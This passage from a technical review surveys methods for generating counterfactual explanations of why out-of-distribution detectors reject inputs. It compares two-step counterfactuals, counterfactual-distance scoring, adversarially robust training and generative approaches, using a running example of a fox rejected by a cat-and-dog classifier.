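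These counterfactuals changed only 0.5 to 1.4 features on average and identified between 4% and 50% of the noisy ones. The tree also only approximates the real system. For one combination of classifier and dataset, it rejected just 31% of the inputs that the system had rejected. The system may still reject an altered input that the tree accepts, so the user should run the system on that input before relying on the explanation.

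Neither study tested whether the explanations help people. The features also had names, such as "alcohol", so a user could understand a change to one of them, whereas a change to a single pixel would mean nothing to the user.

### Changing the surroundings first, then the object

*Two-step counterfactual generation for OOD examples* (Keshtmand, Santos-Rodriguez and Lawry, 2023) splits the change into two steps. An input is far-OOD if it differs from the known classes in every respect, and near-OOD if it shares their general properties but lacks the features that identify a class. Suppose the known classes are red triangles and blue circles. A purple hexagon is far-OOD. Making it blue moves it to near-OOD, and then making it a circle brings it into a known class. The size of each step shows which kind of difference matters more.

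The method finds the main directions of variation in the data and separates those that help to identify the class from those that don't. It then changes the input to make it more typical of the known data, first in the directions that don't help to identify the class and then in those that do. In a photograph of a fox in snow, the first step might replace the snow with grass and the second might change the fox. But if the dogs in the training set always stood on grass and the cats never did, the method would treat grass as part of what identifies a dog.

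The researchers compared the method with three existing ones on five tables of data. They measured the total change and how typical the results were in each group of directions. They also calculated an AUROC for telling known data from the counterfactuals, treating a lower value as better. The table gives the lowest figure that any other method achieved.

| Dataset | Total change, two-step | Total change, best other | AUROC, two-step | AUROC, best other |
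|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 11.8 | 8.8 | 0.860 | 0.994 |
| Diabetes | 3.9 | 5.3 | 0.052 | 0.364 |
| Heart | 8.9 | 10.5 | 0.382 | 0.384 |
| Thyroid | 3.6 | 9.7 | 0.312 | 0.686 |
| Cardio | 10.9 | 21.1 | 0.918 | 0.898 |

The two-step method usually made smaller changes, but the AUROC figures are harder to interpret. A value of 0.5 would mean that the counterfactuals were indistinguishable from known data. The value of 0.052 means that they nearly always looked more typical than real examples, which does not mean they looked realistic. The counterfactuals that scored 0.918 were still easy to tell apart from known data, so many of them might not have been accepted. The method requires only that the input become more typical, not that it reach a threshold.

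Making the change in one step, with a single model of typical data, led to larger total changes on all five datasets. On Heart and Cardio, which have more features, the AUROC was no better with both steps than with one alone. Keshtmand and colleagues say the method currently suits data with few features, because it has to try many combinations of directions, and they did not test it on images.

### Distance to a counterfactual as the score

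*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* uses counterfactuals to make the decision as well as to explain it. These counterfactuals change the predicted class, whereas the ones described so far change a rejection into an acceptance. For each of the other $K-1$ known classes, the method finds a feature vector $f'_c$ that the classifier assigns to class $c$. If $t$ is the predicted class and $\mu$ is the average feature vector of the training images, the score is

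$$S(x)=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c\neq t}\frac{\lVert f'_c-f(x)\rVert}{\lVert f(x)-\mu\rVert}.$$

A low score means the image could easily change class, so the detector rejects it. On CIFAR-100, the method averaged an AUROC of 0.971 and an FPR95 of 13.8%, while the best figures among eight other scores were 0.829 and 50.5%. On CIFAR-10, it was about level with the best of them. It also had the best averages on a 200-class version of ImageNet, but there it accepted 74% of the unknown images whose classes were closest to the known ones.

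The explanation shows the nearest training images from the predicted class and from each of the other classes. In one example, a network trained on the digits 0 to 5 labelled an 8 as a 3. The 8 looked quite different from the nearest 3s. It was closer to some 2s, but didn't look much like them either. The network also labelled an oddly written 5 as a 0, but the nearest images from other classes were 5s that clearly resembled it. A user could conclude that the first digit was new to the network and the second was a familiar digit in unfamiliar handwriting.

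These are real images, so the method doesn't have to generate anything, but they don't show what change would have led to acceptance. A change just large enough to turn the 3 into a 2 would leave the image at the boundary between the two classes, and the method is based on the assumption that unknown images lie there. The paper acknowledges that it demonstrates the explanations only through case studies.

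### Changes too small to see

The smallest change that gains acceptance may be invisible. In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) tested a standard CIFAR-10 network with the maximum softmax probability as the score. Its average AUROC was 0.942. When they replaced each unknown image with the highest-scoring version they could find close to it, the AUROC fell to 0.016. The largest change they allowed, spread evenly over the image, would alter each colour value by less than 2% of its range.

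*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) describes the best current detectors as highly susceptible to such changes too. It proposes a defence that uses the median score of many noisy copies of an image.

For the fox, the counterfactual could therefore be a photograph that looks identical to the original. It would solve the optimisation problem and show that the detector is fragile, but the user would learn nothing from it about tails.

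Augustin and colleagues address this by training the network differently. During training, they alter the known images in the most misleading way they can find and require the correct label. They also alter sample outliers this way and require equal probabilities for all classes. The AUROC under attack rose to 0.843, and accuracy on normal images fell from 96.2% to 93.5%. Altering an image to raise the network's confidence in a class now made visible features appear, such as pointed ears for cats and antlers for deer. This method needs no generative model, but the retrained network is a different detector, so its counterfactuals can't explain a rejection by the original one.

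### Keeping the changes realistic

Another approach keeps the network and uses a generative model to restrict the changes to plausible images. In *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion*, Luu, Le and colleagues (2025) use a visual explanation to choose the region to change, then a diffusion model to make the result look real. They designed this for class labels, and with a rejection the map might point to the wrong region. If the method could change only the snout, the fox would score at most 4.5, with a typical dog's snout, and the detector would still reject it.

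If the generative model learned only from cats, dogs and horses, it might also turn the fox into some sort of dog before the search begins, and the user would then see changes that the detector did not require. A simple check is to have the model reproduce the fox without any deliberate change and run the detector on the result. If the detector accepts it, the model's own errors were enough to gain acceptance. *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations* (Delaney, Greene and Keane, 2021) makes the more general point that it is often hard to tell whether a generated explanation has a sound basis in the training data.

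### Many possible destinations

The fox could also be accepted as a cat if it had the ears and snout of an average accepted cat, which would raise its cat logit from 3.0 to 6.0. A search for the smallest change would report only the dog's tail, although the cat version might be more informative to someone who had noticed the catlike ears.

In *Reimagining Anomalies*, Liznerski, Varshneya and colleagues (2024) produce several counterfactuals for each image. They train a generator to make the detector's anomaly score low while changing the image as little as possible. A second network must be able to tell the different kinds of change apart, which stops the generator from producing the same counterfactual every time.

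In one test, the normal images were red digits and 1s of any colour. For a green 7, one counterfactual removed the horizontal bar to make a green 1, and another kept the 7 but made it red. A heatmap marked only the bar, so it showed where the shape was wrong but not that the colour mattered.

The results depended on the detector and the images. On the coloured digits, the two better detectors barely separated the counterfactuals from normal images, with AUROCs of about 0.56. On plain digits, the AUROCs were 0.72 and 0.81, so these detectors still scored some counterfactuals as abnormal. With a weaker detector, the generator sometimes reproduced the original anomaly. On CIFAR-10 photographs, the counterfactuals for one of the better detectors were, by a standard measure, much less similar to normal images than the anomalies themselves were.

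### "It would be accepted if it were a dog"

*Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) raises the more basic objection that an OOD image cannot lead to a reliable or interpretable counterfactual, and argues that the system should withhold the explanation. It shows this with a counterfactual for the test image that a handwritten-digit classifier was most uncertain about.

The objection is convincing for an object such as a teapot. Almost every part would have to be replaced before the detector accepted it as a dog, and the user would learn only that a teapot isn't a dog. The objection is weaker for the fox, where changing one part is enough. A counterfactual can also be useful when the class is known but the photograph is poor. If the detector would accept a sharper version of the blurred cat or dog, the user can take another photograph.

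The counterfactual may help a developer even though nobody can change the real fox's tail. It shows that the detector would accept a fox with a dog's tail, which would be a mistake because the animal is still not a dog. The developer could test the detector on real animals that resemble dogs more closely than the fox does. If the detector accepts too many of them, the developer could raise the threshold or retrain the network.
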